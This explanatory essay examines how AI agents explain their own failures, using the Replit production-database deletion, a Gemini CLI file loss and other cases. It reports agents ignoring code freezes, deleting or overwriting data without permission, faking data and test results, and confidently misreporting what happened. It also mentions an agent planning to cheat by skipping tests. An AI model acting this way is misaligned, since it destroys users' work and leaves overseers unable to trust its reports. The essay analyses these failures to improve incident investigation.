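# When AI agents explain their failures in human terms: what the explanations show and how they mislead investigations

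## What an agent does when it is asked why it failed

An AI agent is a language model that operates tools, such as a command line, a database or a shopping site, over many steps. Agents make mistakes, some of them expensive. The person who finds the damage often asks the agent, in the same chat window, why it did that, and the agent usually answers. Since 2025 several of these answers have made the news because they read like the confession of a distressed employee. In the best-known one, from July 2025, an agent that had deleted a database wrote that it "panicked". People decide what to repair based on such answers, so it matters how agents produce them and what they are evidence of.

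In a lower-stakes case in November 2026, Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, received 72 eggs he had not wanted. His AI agent had filled the grocery cart from a photograph of a shopping list. Smith posted part of the conversation on X, and *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reported it. The agent wrote that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs "in the cart you checked out". When asked to explain, it replied that it had no good answer and could find no note of why it chose four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on the list. Smith pointed out that there was no such line. The agent replied, "Then I added them without any reason, and that's on me."

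The reply about the missing note is the best of these answers because it reports a search that found nothing. The misreading was a guess. "Without any reason" sounds candid but was also a guess, since there may have been a cause that no note recorded. The agent may have carried the eggs over from an earlier order, mistaken another item in the photograph for eggs, or accepted a quantity that the shop's site had filled in. A screenshot of the conversation isn't enough to tell which of these happened. By the end, the agent had also stopped mentioning the checkout. If its first message was right, Smith checked out the cart and had the chance to see the four cartons of eggs before paying for them, but "That's on me" puts all the blame on the agent.

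### How the answer gets written

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) point out in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that the software does not always pick the most likely token, and that a chatbot's replies are path-dependent, meaning that each one depends on the prompts and replies before it.

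When Smith asks why, the question is added to the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account when it produces its next words. The window may already contain the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or operator), the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results, and anything the model wrote to itself along the way. The model then continues this text. It produces its explanation by the same process that put eggs in the cart, with no special routine for explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models' explanations of themselves in general.

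Several things affect which answer an agent gives. A question that begins "Why did you" presupposes a reason, so the agent is likely to give one. The transcript rules out some reasons. Training on human writing supplies possible ones, since people who botch an errand commonly write that they misread the list, were tired, or lost their nerve. Training on human feedback then favours answers that people like, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work on the resulting tendency to agree with the user. Once Smith had typed that the list contained no eggs, the explanation that the agent had misread it no longer fitted the text in the context window, and a concession became more likely.

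Agents often explain their failures with reasons that people would give. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) sorted the reasons that agents gave when they failed a long test of consistency. Impulse or craving accounted for 37.4 per cent and fatigue or depletion for 10.6 per cent, although software has no body that could crave or tire. Giving the agents personas of different ages changed the mix of reasons, but the personas may also have changed the causes of failure. That objection is weaker for another comparison in the study. Connecting agents through a shared broadcast, instead of isolating them, barely changed the failure rate but introduced a new excuse, social contagion, in 5.0 per cent of cases.

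Agents also readily blame themselves. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models guessed which answer a teenager had written, were told the truth, and then explained their errors. Across 603 sessions, only 4 explanations attributed the error to the text or the setup. The model that described the bias behind its errors most fluently was also the one most affected by it. The paper concludes that such explanations are "a genre of plausible text generation" and a poor guide to the process behind the judgment. A model can even take the blame for something that never happened. In the AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger falsely accuses ChatGPT of having urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and it apologizes.

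The model still has more to draw on than an outsider would. As it processes the question, it uses internal activity computed over every earlier token in the window. If the model and the text are unchanged, that includes much of the activity that produced the faulty action, and it may well contain some trace of what drove the action. But the model has no separate record, made at the time of the tool call, of which parts of the input led to the call. Herrewijnen and colleagues make a stronger claim, based on how models are built, that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. How much a model can actually report about itself has to be measured, and researchers have run experiments to do so.

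Rereading also fails when the text has changed. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told, but it began deleting them. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the software appears to have dropped the rule from the context window while fitting a very large inbox into it. When Yue asked afterwards whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it, you're right to be upset." If the rule was gone, the agent most likely got it from Yue's question, which had just restated it. In that case, an engineer who believed the reply would investigate why the agent disobeyed the rule and miss that the software had removed it.

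An agent may fail to use a fact when it acts, even if the fact is still in its context window. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined agents moving through a grid. In three cases, an agent walked into a wall although the model correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked about the same position. Three cases are few, but they are enough to show that a model can report a fact correctly when asked and still not use it when acting.

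### The records of an incident

An investigator may have up to three records to work from, and they differ in who wrote them and when.

The software around the model writes the action log, recording each tool call and its result. The log can show that the agent added four cartons to the cart, when it did so, and what the site returned, but not why the agent did it. The log can also be incomplete. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log consists of page snapshots, which may not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session. They therefore want developers to keep the inputs and outputs of every component, along with the errors the tools reported.

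Running reasoning is the text that the model writes before or while it acts. It is useful because the model writes it before anyone has complained or asked for an excuse. It can reveal a false assumption or an explicitly stated plan. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning during an evaluation included a strategy for cheating by skipping the tests of its code. They also note that such text does not always match the computation that leads to the action, and that penalising a model during training for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

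The after-the-fact account is what the model writes once the action is over, usually because someone asked. It often contains a human-like self-description, in which the agent describes itself in terms of emotion, character or guilt. An account can summarize a long session and point to a line in the log worth reading, and the guesses in it may be good, but each claim still needs to be checked against the other records. Accounts leave out a great deal. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), agents' reports on their own work mentioned about one action in eleven. Accounts also contain errors, and *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found that these remained substantial even when the failure was plainly visible to the model.

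### Plausible and faithful

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds right to a reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the behaviour. The misread shopping list was a plausible explanation until someone looked at the list. Plausibility depends on the reader as well as the text. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a patient may accept a technical explanation in which a doctor spots the flaw. They also cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even though the answers were wrong.

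Psychologists found the same gap in people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the pair's position, and when the interviewer raised it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

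Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who are asked why they did something judge which cause would make sense, drawing on explanations from their culture, rather than consulting a memory of the process. Knit and weave make more sense as reasons to like stockings than their place on a table does. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea by having participants read a long file on a job applicant. Five details varied, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her, then estimated how each detail had influenced their ratings. A separate group estimated the influence of each detail from a one-line description, without seeing the file.

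The participants and the outsiders gave nearly the same estimates, with correlations between .77 and .99, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both groups were accurate about judgments of the applicant's intelligence, with the participants' estimates correlating .94 with the true effects and the outsiders' .98. For judgments of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the participants' estimates bore almost no relation to the true effects (correlations from −.31 to .14), and the outsiders did no better. Evidently, people can be right about themselves without inside knowledge when the usual explanation happens to be true. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

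The same standard applies to agents. An investigator can give the transcript to an engineer, or to a different model, and ask for the likely reason for the failure. If that guess matches the agent's own explanation, the explanation adds nothing an outsider couldn't supply. When a shopping agent says it misread the list, for example, an outsider would have guessed the same.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged some of the limits of their 1977 paper. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and the studies do not show that people could never report accurately. A recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the usual reading confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This may be sound philosophy, but it is little help to anyone investigating an incident, because they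 need to find the cause.

Researchers also disagree about how far the comparison with people extends. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) links models' explanations to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain lesions give coherent, confident and false reasons for what they did. Pantsar and Fabry reject that word for chatbots' factual mistakes, along with "hallucinating" and "bullshitting", because they think none of these terms for human behavior improves our understanding of the machine. They have a point here, because confabulating patients believe their stories, and the comparison implies that the model does too, which nobody has demonstrated. The human studies are best taken as a warning that a fluent, confident reason can be wrong, and as the source of a good test.

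### How investigators look for causes

Safety investigators have methods that do not depend on any one witness. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide for hospitals, has the review team begin with a timeline of the event and mark the gaps in what is known. The team then examines the equipment and documents and interviews the people involved. Those people should not sit on the team, because they may feel guilty and insist on excessive remedies, or they may steer the inquiry away from their own part in the event. Investigators should treat an agent the same way, asking for its account but keeping it out of the findings until other evidence supports it. A self-reproachful account can lead readers to favour drastic remedies whether or not the agent feels anything.

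With the timeline in place, the team looks for contributing causes. The rules for air accident investigations, which the pilots' federation IFALPA quotes in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), define a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less probable or its consequences less severe. Identifying one does not assign fault. For each condition, the team can ask whether the failure would still have happened, or done as much harm, without it. Usually several conditions pass this test. A working paper of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, states that accidents need a number of enabling factors to come together. The test is too broad, since it would count the existence of grocery deliveries as a contributing factor when someone receives 72 eggs, so the conditions worth listing are the ones that somebody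 can change.

Investigators treat human error as the start of an inquiry, although it passes the test nearly every time and is therefore a tempting place to stop. It doesn't explain why the error was easy to make or why nothing caught it. Investigators using aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, for instance, trace an unsafe act back through the conditions that preceded it to supervision and the organisation. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to agents. They place "cognitive errors", such as overlooking an input, closest to the incident, and add that the term describes a visible flaw in the output and doesn't imply a human-like mental state. They trace these errors back to contextual factors, such as a faulty tool or an ambiguous request, and system factors, such as the training data or the system prompt.

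Agents are in one respect easier to investigate than people, because an investigator with the same model version, settings and tools can rerun the episode with one condition removed. Outputs vary between runs, so a single replay shows little, but with fifty replays the investigator can estimate how often the failure still happens without that condition.

### An invented example

In a made-up incident, a company asks an agent to delete unused database tables. The configuration file contains credentials that allow deletion in the production database, which serves real customers. The agent runs a query to find out which customers still have records in a table of old invoices. The query times out after thirty seconds, but the connecting software returns an empty list instead of an error. The agent writes, "No customers use this table, so it is safe to remove," and deletes the table. It held the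 invoices of 4,000 customers, and the newest backup is nineteen hours old. When asked what happened, the agent writes that it panicked at the empty result and destroyed the data without thinking.

The action log records the query, the empty list and the delete command, and the database's own log records the timeout. The reasoning the agent wrote as it worked contains a wrong inference in an even tone, which is hard to reconcile with its claim to have acted "without thinking". Its explanation mentions panic but omits the timeout. Even an honest rereading of the context window would not have revealed the timeout, because it was never reported there.

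The records do not rule out panic. An action log cannot show a model's internal state, and calm wording does not prove that the state was calm. Even if researchers examined the model and found something that deserved to be called panic, every condition described below would still be there.

| Condition | Without it, would the data have gone? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The credentials permitted deletion in production | No; the database would have refused | Give the agent read-only credentials |
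| The software turned a timeout into an empty list | Probably not; replays can measure it | Pass the error on to the agent |
| No one had to approve the deletion | Only if a person had approved it anyway | Require approval outside the model |
| The model took "empty" to mean "unused" | No, on this run | Instruct the agent to check before deleting |
| The newest backup was nineteen hours old | Yes, but the company would have lost less | Back up every hour |

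The explanation "It panicked" suggests other repairs, such as telling the agent in the system prompt to stay calm, adding a sterner warning in capital letters, or switching to a model with a steadier manner. In patient safety, measures like these are considered weak. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Action hierarchy tool* rates solutions that address human error directly, such as training, as generally weaker than changes to the system. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* lists warnings and new policies among the weaker measures, which would also count against the fourth repair in the table. It lists double checks there too, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on the approval step, since Smith seems to have checked out a cart with 72 eggs in it.

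These rankings come from hospitals and may not fully apply to agents. Retraining a model, for example, changes every copy of it at once, which no staff course can do. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* also say that weaker measures are often necessary, though unlikely to be enough alone. The case for restricting the credentials doesn't depend on the rankings, because a read-only account cannot delete a table whatever state the model is in. The other repairs need to be measured, which the Joint Commission asks for anyway. Investigators can force the timeout, run the same request a hundred times before the change and a hundred times after it, and count the deletions.

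## Replit, July 2025: the agent that said it panicked

Replit is an online platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin used it to build a web app around a database of business contacts. Lemkin invests in software companies and founded SaaStr, a community for people who run them. He posted about the project on X almost every day, and on 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted the whole database during a code freeze. In one of his screenshots the agent wrote that it had "panicked".

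Most public information about the incident comes from those posts and from short statements by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Lemkin published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events. However, the dates on the posts are enough to establish the order of the main events.

### The order of events

Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, reports that by the fourth day, well before the deletion, the agent was overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs. It had also invented people, begun to overwrite the company's real database with fake entries, and built a fake algorithm that made the app seem to work. On 17 July, the eighth day according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained that the agent "was lying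 and being deceptive all day". He wrote that it kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and lied about the unit tests, small automatic checks on parts of a program.

By then, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. A company can enforce a freeze by withdrawing permissions, but Lemkin's consisted only of written instructions. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent's instruction file, replit.md, prohibited any change without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first.

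The deletion seems to have come at the end of that eighth day. In a post of 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had rewritten the core pages the day before, and then "it deleted our production database." By the agent's count, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The first sign of the deletion in the screenshots is the agent's message that "the database appears empty". Lemkin suspected a deletion and questioned the agent, which wrote that it had run a database command without permission. It also told him the data could not be restored. He tried the platform's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. By 20 July Masad had replied on X that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible".

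Lemkin's dated posts show that he was complaining about fake data before the agent deleted the database, and no dated post places any invented records after the deletion. Several journalists nevertheless described the invented data as an attempt to hide the deletion. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) lists the fabricated reports and user data as part of the cover-up. In a video on LinkedIn, Lemkin also described a set of 4,000 records about fictional people. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) lists this set among the agent's other errors without saying when it appeared, and it may belong with the fake entries of the first week.

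The confusion probably began with Lemkin's own words. He wrote that the agent was "covering up" bugs. He also wrote that it "hid and lied about" the deletion, which may be partly true. If the agent had already run the command when it reported an empty database, it left out the most important fact. But it then told him that everything was permanently gone, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the deletion.

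The diagnosis depends on whether the fake records appeared before or after the deletion. Creating them afterward suggests an agent that hides its mistakes, but if they were already in the unfinished app, they suggest one that makes broken features look finished. An engineer would investigate the second problem by looking at how the agent tests its work, and would find it in sessions where nobody had lost any data.

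### What Lemkin asked and what the agent answered

In its best-known message, the agent wrote "I made a catastrophic error in judgment" and said it had run `npm run db:push` without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". Lemkin did not publish the question that prompted this first mention of panic.

The prompts behind some of the later messages are known. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes and repeated the question almost word for word as a statement. Lemkin also asked it to rate the severity of what it had done on a 100-point scale, and it gave itself 95. When he pressed it on why, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

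The score is of no use to an investigator, because Lemkin asked for a number and nothing defined what 95 points would mean or how a 70 would differ. The second mention of panic adds little to the first, which was probably still in the context window when the agent wrote the second. Some articles quoted both, which makes the second look like separate evidence.

The conversation had also been full of accusations and apologies for days. Gil reports that on the seventh day the agent called itself "lazy and deceptive" and apologized. On the eighth day, at Lemkin's request, it wrote an apology email, which according to Tom's Hardware contained lies or half-truths. Lemkin had started calling the agent "Replie". This history made another confession likely, whatever had caused the deletion.

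In projects that use Drizzle, a common database toolkit, a script named `db:push` usually changes the database's structure to match a description in the code. It can drop a table along with everything in it, but it isn't an instruction to delete all the data. The agent also said the database looked empty *before* it ran the command. Perhaps a faulty query failed to show the records, or perhaps something had already removed them, in which case the agent confessed to the wrong act. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted production data but did not name the command. "I panicked" makes the agent's explanation feel complete, so a reader can easily miss that nobody has said why the database looked empty.

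### The rollback as a test of the account

The agent made several claims that other evidence can confirm or refute. The most useful is its claim about recovery, because Lemkin tested it within about a day. The agent had told him that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

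| What the agent wrote | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It deleted production data | Masad confirmed it |
| It broke an instruction to ask first | The instruction was in replit.md |
| It destroyed months of work | Lemkin had begun the app about a week earlier; heise puts his loss at around 100 hours |
| A rollback was impossible | The rollback worked |
| There were no automatic backups | A backup existed, according to heise and Masad |
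| It panicked | None for or against |

The agent's accurate claims were about the instruction and its own commands, which were probably in its context window. Its false claims about recovery were about Replit's platform, which it could not see from the conversation. Masad explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", though The Stack quotes Replit's public quick-start guide, which states that a rollback also reverses database changes. The agent wrote the true and false claims in the same certain, self-accusing tone, so Lemkin could not use the tone to tell them apart.

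"Months of work" is an odd mistake because it makes the agent look worse. SaaStr may have spent more than a week collecting the contacts, but it had not spent that long building the app. An agent trying to escape blame would probably not overstate the damage, and it would have had every reason to mention the rollback. Both errors are consistent with the model writing the kind of confession that suited the conversation, in which the loss is total and the agent is entirely to blame.

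The agent's false claim about rollback shows that, in this conversation, it stated things confidently without any basis, which is reason enough not to accept "panicked" on its word. The false claim doesn't show that "panicked" was also false. An agent can be wrong about a platform's backup system and still report something correct about itself, just as a driver who knows nothing about engines can truthfully say that he was tired.

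Lemkin could also have lost the data by believing the agent. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly calls the recovery lucky, because Lemkin went against the agent's advice. Lemkin told Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, that if he had known better, he would have challenged what the agent said about the deletion and found out that it was wrong.

### What Replit repaired

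Gil quotes Masad promising a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Over the following weeks, Replit announced new features, and we have to infer the contributing causes from these.

The most important repair was to separate the development and production databases. A Replit blog post listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur states that "until now" apps had used one database for both development and live customer data. According to Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, the old design used a single database because it made changes simpler. With two databases, the agent's command would have reached only the development copy. Masad wrote that the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically", which is a little too strong. According to Replit's current documentation, the platform automatically applies structural changes to the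 production database when a user publishes an app, so a bad change might still get through, but only after a person has decided to publish.

"I panicked" would not lead an engineer to this cause, and it even draws attention away from it. The agent had no database to work in other than the production one, but the confession makes it sound as though it had strayed there when it should have stayed out. Lemkin did not know the database was shared, either. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* calls the shared database the biggest issue and says, "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database." If Gil's account of the fourth day is right, the agent was already damaging real records then, for the same reason and with no mention of panic.

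Replit also built a planning mode, in which the user can discuss the project with the agent while the agent can't change any code. This was meant to fix the problem that the code freeze had existed only as a written instruction. The agent's account was of some help here, because it named the instruction it had broken, and an engineer who looked that up would soon find that nothing enforced it. But the word "panicked" suggests that the agent would have respected the freeze if it had stayed calm. Lemkin's posts contradict this, because they describe an agent that broke freezes routinely. On the morning of 18 July he described it as "constantly ignoring code freezes", and on 20 July, after the recovery, he wrote that it had broken another one within seconds. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would truly enforce a freeze, and the doubt is reasonable, since the protection lasts only as long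 as the user stays in that mode.

The remaining repairs concern recovery. Masad promised that the agent would have to search Replit's documentation, and he pointed to a one-click restore of the whole project. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* describes checkpoints that automatically save a project's state so that the user can return to it. The missing documentation counts as a contributing cause because it nearly made the loss permanent, though it did not cause the deletion. "Panicked" does not describe this problem, and the agent could not report that it lacked documents it had never seen.

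The announced repairs do not cover two things in the agent's sentence. The first is the empty result. "When I saw the database appeared empty" is the best lead in the confession because it describes an observation that an engineer could reproduce. The second is the agent's conduct, because it got an alarming result and changed the database when it should have stopped to check. "Panicked" is a fair everyday description of that behaviour, whether or not anything like panic took place inside the model, and a developer could act on it by training or instructing the agent to stop when it gets an unexpected result. "Acted without checking" would have described the same behaviour without raising the question of whether the model panicked.

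### How the word travelled

SFist's headline presents panic as the start of a chain of events. Nolan's headline in *Fortune*, which describes the tool deleting a database and then apologizing, stays closer to what is known. But the summary under it lists "panicking in response to empty queries" among the things the agent "admitted", a word that implies the claim is true. Another headline, discussed on the forum Tildes, begins *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* and ends with "I panicked instead of thinking". It combines the untestable claim about panic with the exaggerated one about months of work.

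The false claim that the data could not be recovered spread in the same way. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* reported that the agent had "irrevocably" deleted all the user's work. Analytics India Magazine wrote that "the AI's own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion", but those logs were the agent's chat messages. The deletion was reversible, so a real action log could not have shown that it was permanent.

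Other writers were more careful. The Register described the screenshots as "what appear to be Replit messages", and The Stack wrote that the agent was "claiming" to have panicked. HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners With Read-Only Mode* identified the single database as the problem. One of the best questions came from a reader, who asked in the comments under the Tom's Hardware article why the AI had access to production databases at all.

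Lemkin's explanation changed over time. SaaStr's first article put "panicked" in quotation marks and listed five issues, starting with the shared database. SaaStr's later *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* says that "the catastrophic moment came when the AI agent panicked". It draws three lessons from the failure: the project was too complicated, security came too late and the app was not modular. It leaves out the shared database, the cause that Replit had repaired. It also gives what it calls the agent's "exact message", which differs from the one in the screenshots and begins with "JFC". Lemkin himself had used that abbreviation in July 2025 to comment on the news that the rollback had worked. The guide adds that thousands of entries were "Gone", although he had recovered them.

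### Edwards's case against asking

In August 2025 the journalist Benj Edwards opened an Ars Technica article, *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes*, with the Replit incident. He argues that there is no lasting person behind a name such as ChatGPT or Replit who could remember the mistake and explain it. He also argues that a language model cannot examine its own training or the system around it, so it cannot determine what that system can do. In his account, its explanations of errors come from patterns in its training data, not from any error log or internal state, and depend partly on how the question is worded. Edwards suggests that Lemkin's evident alarm made the agent more likely to reply that recovery was impossible.

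The rollback strongly supports the point about the surrounding system. Masad, who was able to look, gave essentially the same diagnosis when he remarked on the missing documentation. The point about there being no lasting person is stronger for Replit than it may seem. The Stack reports that Lemkin's project ran on two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and heise reports that he had apparently switched to Sonnet by the time of the confession. A user who changes models mid-project may ask one model to explain what another did.

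Lemkin's alarm could plausibly have influenced the agent's false answer, but this is untested. Either the missing documentation or a general tendency of models to assume that deleted data is lost could explain the answer by itself. Replaying the exchange with a worried or a neutral question, with and without the documentation, could separate these causes.

Edwards overstates his case by treating an agent like a chatbot. The giraffe apology in AI Weirdness came from a new conversation, so the model had no past act to refer to. Replit's agent had worked on the app for days, and some of that work was probably still in its context window. It correctly named the instruction it had broken, and Masad confirmed the deletion it admitted. An agent can also use its tools to open a log or run a query before it answers, so asking it what happened can give a user useful leads.

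An explanation that a model generates from familiar patterns can still be true, as the explanations given by Nisbett and Wilson's participants sometimes were. But it needs support from evidence other than the model's own account.

Edwards's strongest claim, that introspection is impossible for language models, is overstated. He cites a 2024 study by Felix Binder and colleagues, which found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better on simple tasks than a second model trained on the same records of that behaviour. This suggests that models have a narrow ability to introspect, although their self-prediction broke down on harder tasks.

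Developers may also be able to make such accounts more honest. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* excerpts an MIT Technology Review report on an experiment in which OpenAI rewarded a model's confessions only for honesty and did not penalise it for the behaviour it confessed to. OpenAI called the first results promising, but other researchers questioned how far anyone should trust even a model trained this way. Lemkin got a false answer about the rollback, and honesty alone would not have given him the right one, because an honest agent without the documentation could at best have told him that it didn't know. Replit's requirement that the agent search the documentation addresses this by giving the agent something to check before it answers.

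## Gemini, summer 2025: self-reproach after lost files and in repeating loops

On 21 July 2025, three days after Lemkin announced the Replit deletion, another agent lost a user's files and wrote a confession. The user, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets a Gemini model run commands on a user's computer. Lemkin had published only screenshots, but Gupta posted his prompt and the commands, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to a purported record of the full session. Outsiders could therefore check both the agent's explanation and Gupta's against the commands.

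### What happened to the files

Gupta was working in a folder he had set aside for experiments. In a request quoted in a Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, he asked Gemini to rename the folder "AI CLI experiments" and move its files to "anuraag_xyz project". Gemini could not rename the folder it was running in and wrote, "Let's try a different approach."

Gemini then ran `mkdir` to create the folder "anuraag_xyz project" in the parent folder. According to Gupta, this command failed and Gemini carried on as if it had worked. Next, Gemini ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where `*` means every file in the current folder and `..` means the parent folder. The command left subfolders behind, so Gemini tried to move those separately. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked Gemini to undo its changes. Gemini looked for the files but didn't find them.

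According to Gupta, `move` treats a target that doesn't exist as a new name for the file. Each file would have been renamed "anuraag_xyz project" and replaced the previous one, until only the last file was left. Gemini could have prevented this by checking the result of each step. Listing the parent folder after `mkdir` would have shown whether the new folder existed, and moving a single file first would have put only that file at risk.

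Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works, that an AI had helped him with the analysis, and that he would welcome corrections. WinBuzzer, in an article collected by the AI Incident Database, called his reconstruction "Gupta's technical analysis", but it was partly another AI-written account after the fact.

Several readers disputed it. Microsoft states on its page about `move` that the command asks before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script. Gemini CLI may have run its commands that way, as one commenter suggested, but the same commenter objected that a `move` with an asterisk would have stopped with an error. Another insisted that Windows would have created the missing folder. Others suspected the sandbox, the restrictions that confine the agent to one folder, because both commands were aimed outside it. These explanations would leave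 different traces on the disk:

| Explanation | What should be on the disk | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each file overwrote the one before | One file named "anuraag_xyz project" | A commenter saw no such file in the session's output |
| Windows refused to move several files to one name | All the files, in the original folder | Gemini reported that this folder was empty |
| Windows created the missing folder | The new folder, with the files in it | Gupta could not find it |
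| The sandbox interfered | Depends on how it handles such commands | Needs a test with the same version of Gemini CLI |

Anyone with a Windows computer can test the first three in a few minutes, but they need to know which shell, or command interpreter, Gemini CLI used. The database's editor calls the record the "full powershell conversation", and in PowerShell `move` runs a different command from the one Microsoft's page describes.

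Gemini's confession mixes useful and useless statements. It wrote that it had "failed you completely and catastrophically" and that its review of the commands confirmed its "gross incompetence". In the next sentence, which Slashdot quotes in part, it suggested that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". This hypothesis is sensible, suitably hedged, and close to the one Gupta published. Gemini also wrote that it couldn't find the files because security constraints kept it from searching outside the project directory. The same constraints may explain why `mkdir` failed, so this is probably the best lead in the message.

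The confession also contradicts itself. Gemini wrote that the files had gone to "an unknown location" and then called the failure "irreversible". An agent that doesn't know where files are and can't look for them has no grounds for calling them unrecoverable. Days earlier, Replit's agent had wrongly made the same kind of claim about the rollback. Gemini may have been right, but the sensible response was to search the whole disk.

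If "gross incompetence" caused the loss, that would seem to call for replacing the agent, and Gupta wrote that he was ready to pay for Claude, Anthropic's rival model. Commenters replied that Claude had deleted their files. One had asked it to remove a single function, and it deleted the whole file. They advised keeping earlier versions of everything and running any agent where it can't reach important data. These precautions would help whichever explanation of Gupta's loss is correct.

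### "I am a disgrace"

Gemini models also wrote this way when they had not lost any data. In the Hacker News discussion, one user quoted a series of apologies from a single coding session, including "I am beyond embarrassed." The same user reported that Gemini opened replies with "You are absolutely right. My apologies" even when the user had typed nothing since the first prompt.

In June 2025 Duncan Haldane posted a more extreme example on X. Cook (2025) reproduces the text in *Self-loathing AI*. Gemini calls the code and the test "cursed" and itself "a fool", and writes that it can no longer be trusted and will delete all the files it created. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* reports that Gemini then deleted them, but the text in Cook contains only the announcement. Confirming the deletion would require an action log.

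PC Gamer describes the best-known case, a session posted by a Reddit user. Gemini began "cautiously optimistic" about fixing a bug but failed repeatedly. It then called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet, the universe, all possible and impossible universes, and eventually "everything" and "nothing". After that, it wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, replied on X that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that "Gemini is not having that bad of a day". Windows Central reports that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had made some updates and was still working on a permanent fix. According to Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025), Gemini told users who asked about the episode that it has no feelings and that this was just a bug. This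 denial is no better evidence than the confessions, because the model wrote it in a different conversation, without access to the sessions in question, and because it is the answer most people would expect from a chatbot.

### How a sentence comes to repeat itself

In ordinary text, a sentence that has occurred five times in a row is very likely to occur a sixth time, because such passages are usually refrains, lists or copying errors. A model trained on that text learns to continue the pattern. Its own output becomes part of the text it continues, so each repetition makes the next one more likely.

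By the end of the Reddit session, the chance that the model would repeat "I am a disgrace" after each time it wrote it was probably close to 100 per cent. If the chance were fixed at 90 per cent, a run of 85 further repetitions would occur about once in 8,000 tries. At 99 per cent, it would occur about 43 per cent of the time. Any sentence could repeat this way, whatever its subject.

The list before the repetition also follows a pattern. Each sentence reuses "I am a disgrace to" and names something larger than the last, until nothing larger is left. That may be why the model then repeated only "I am a disgrace."

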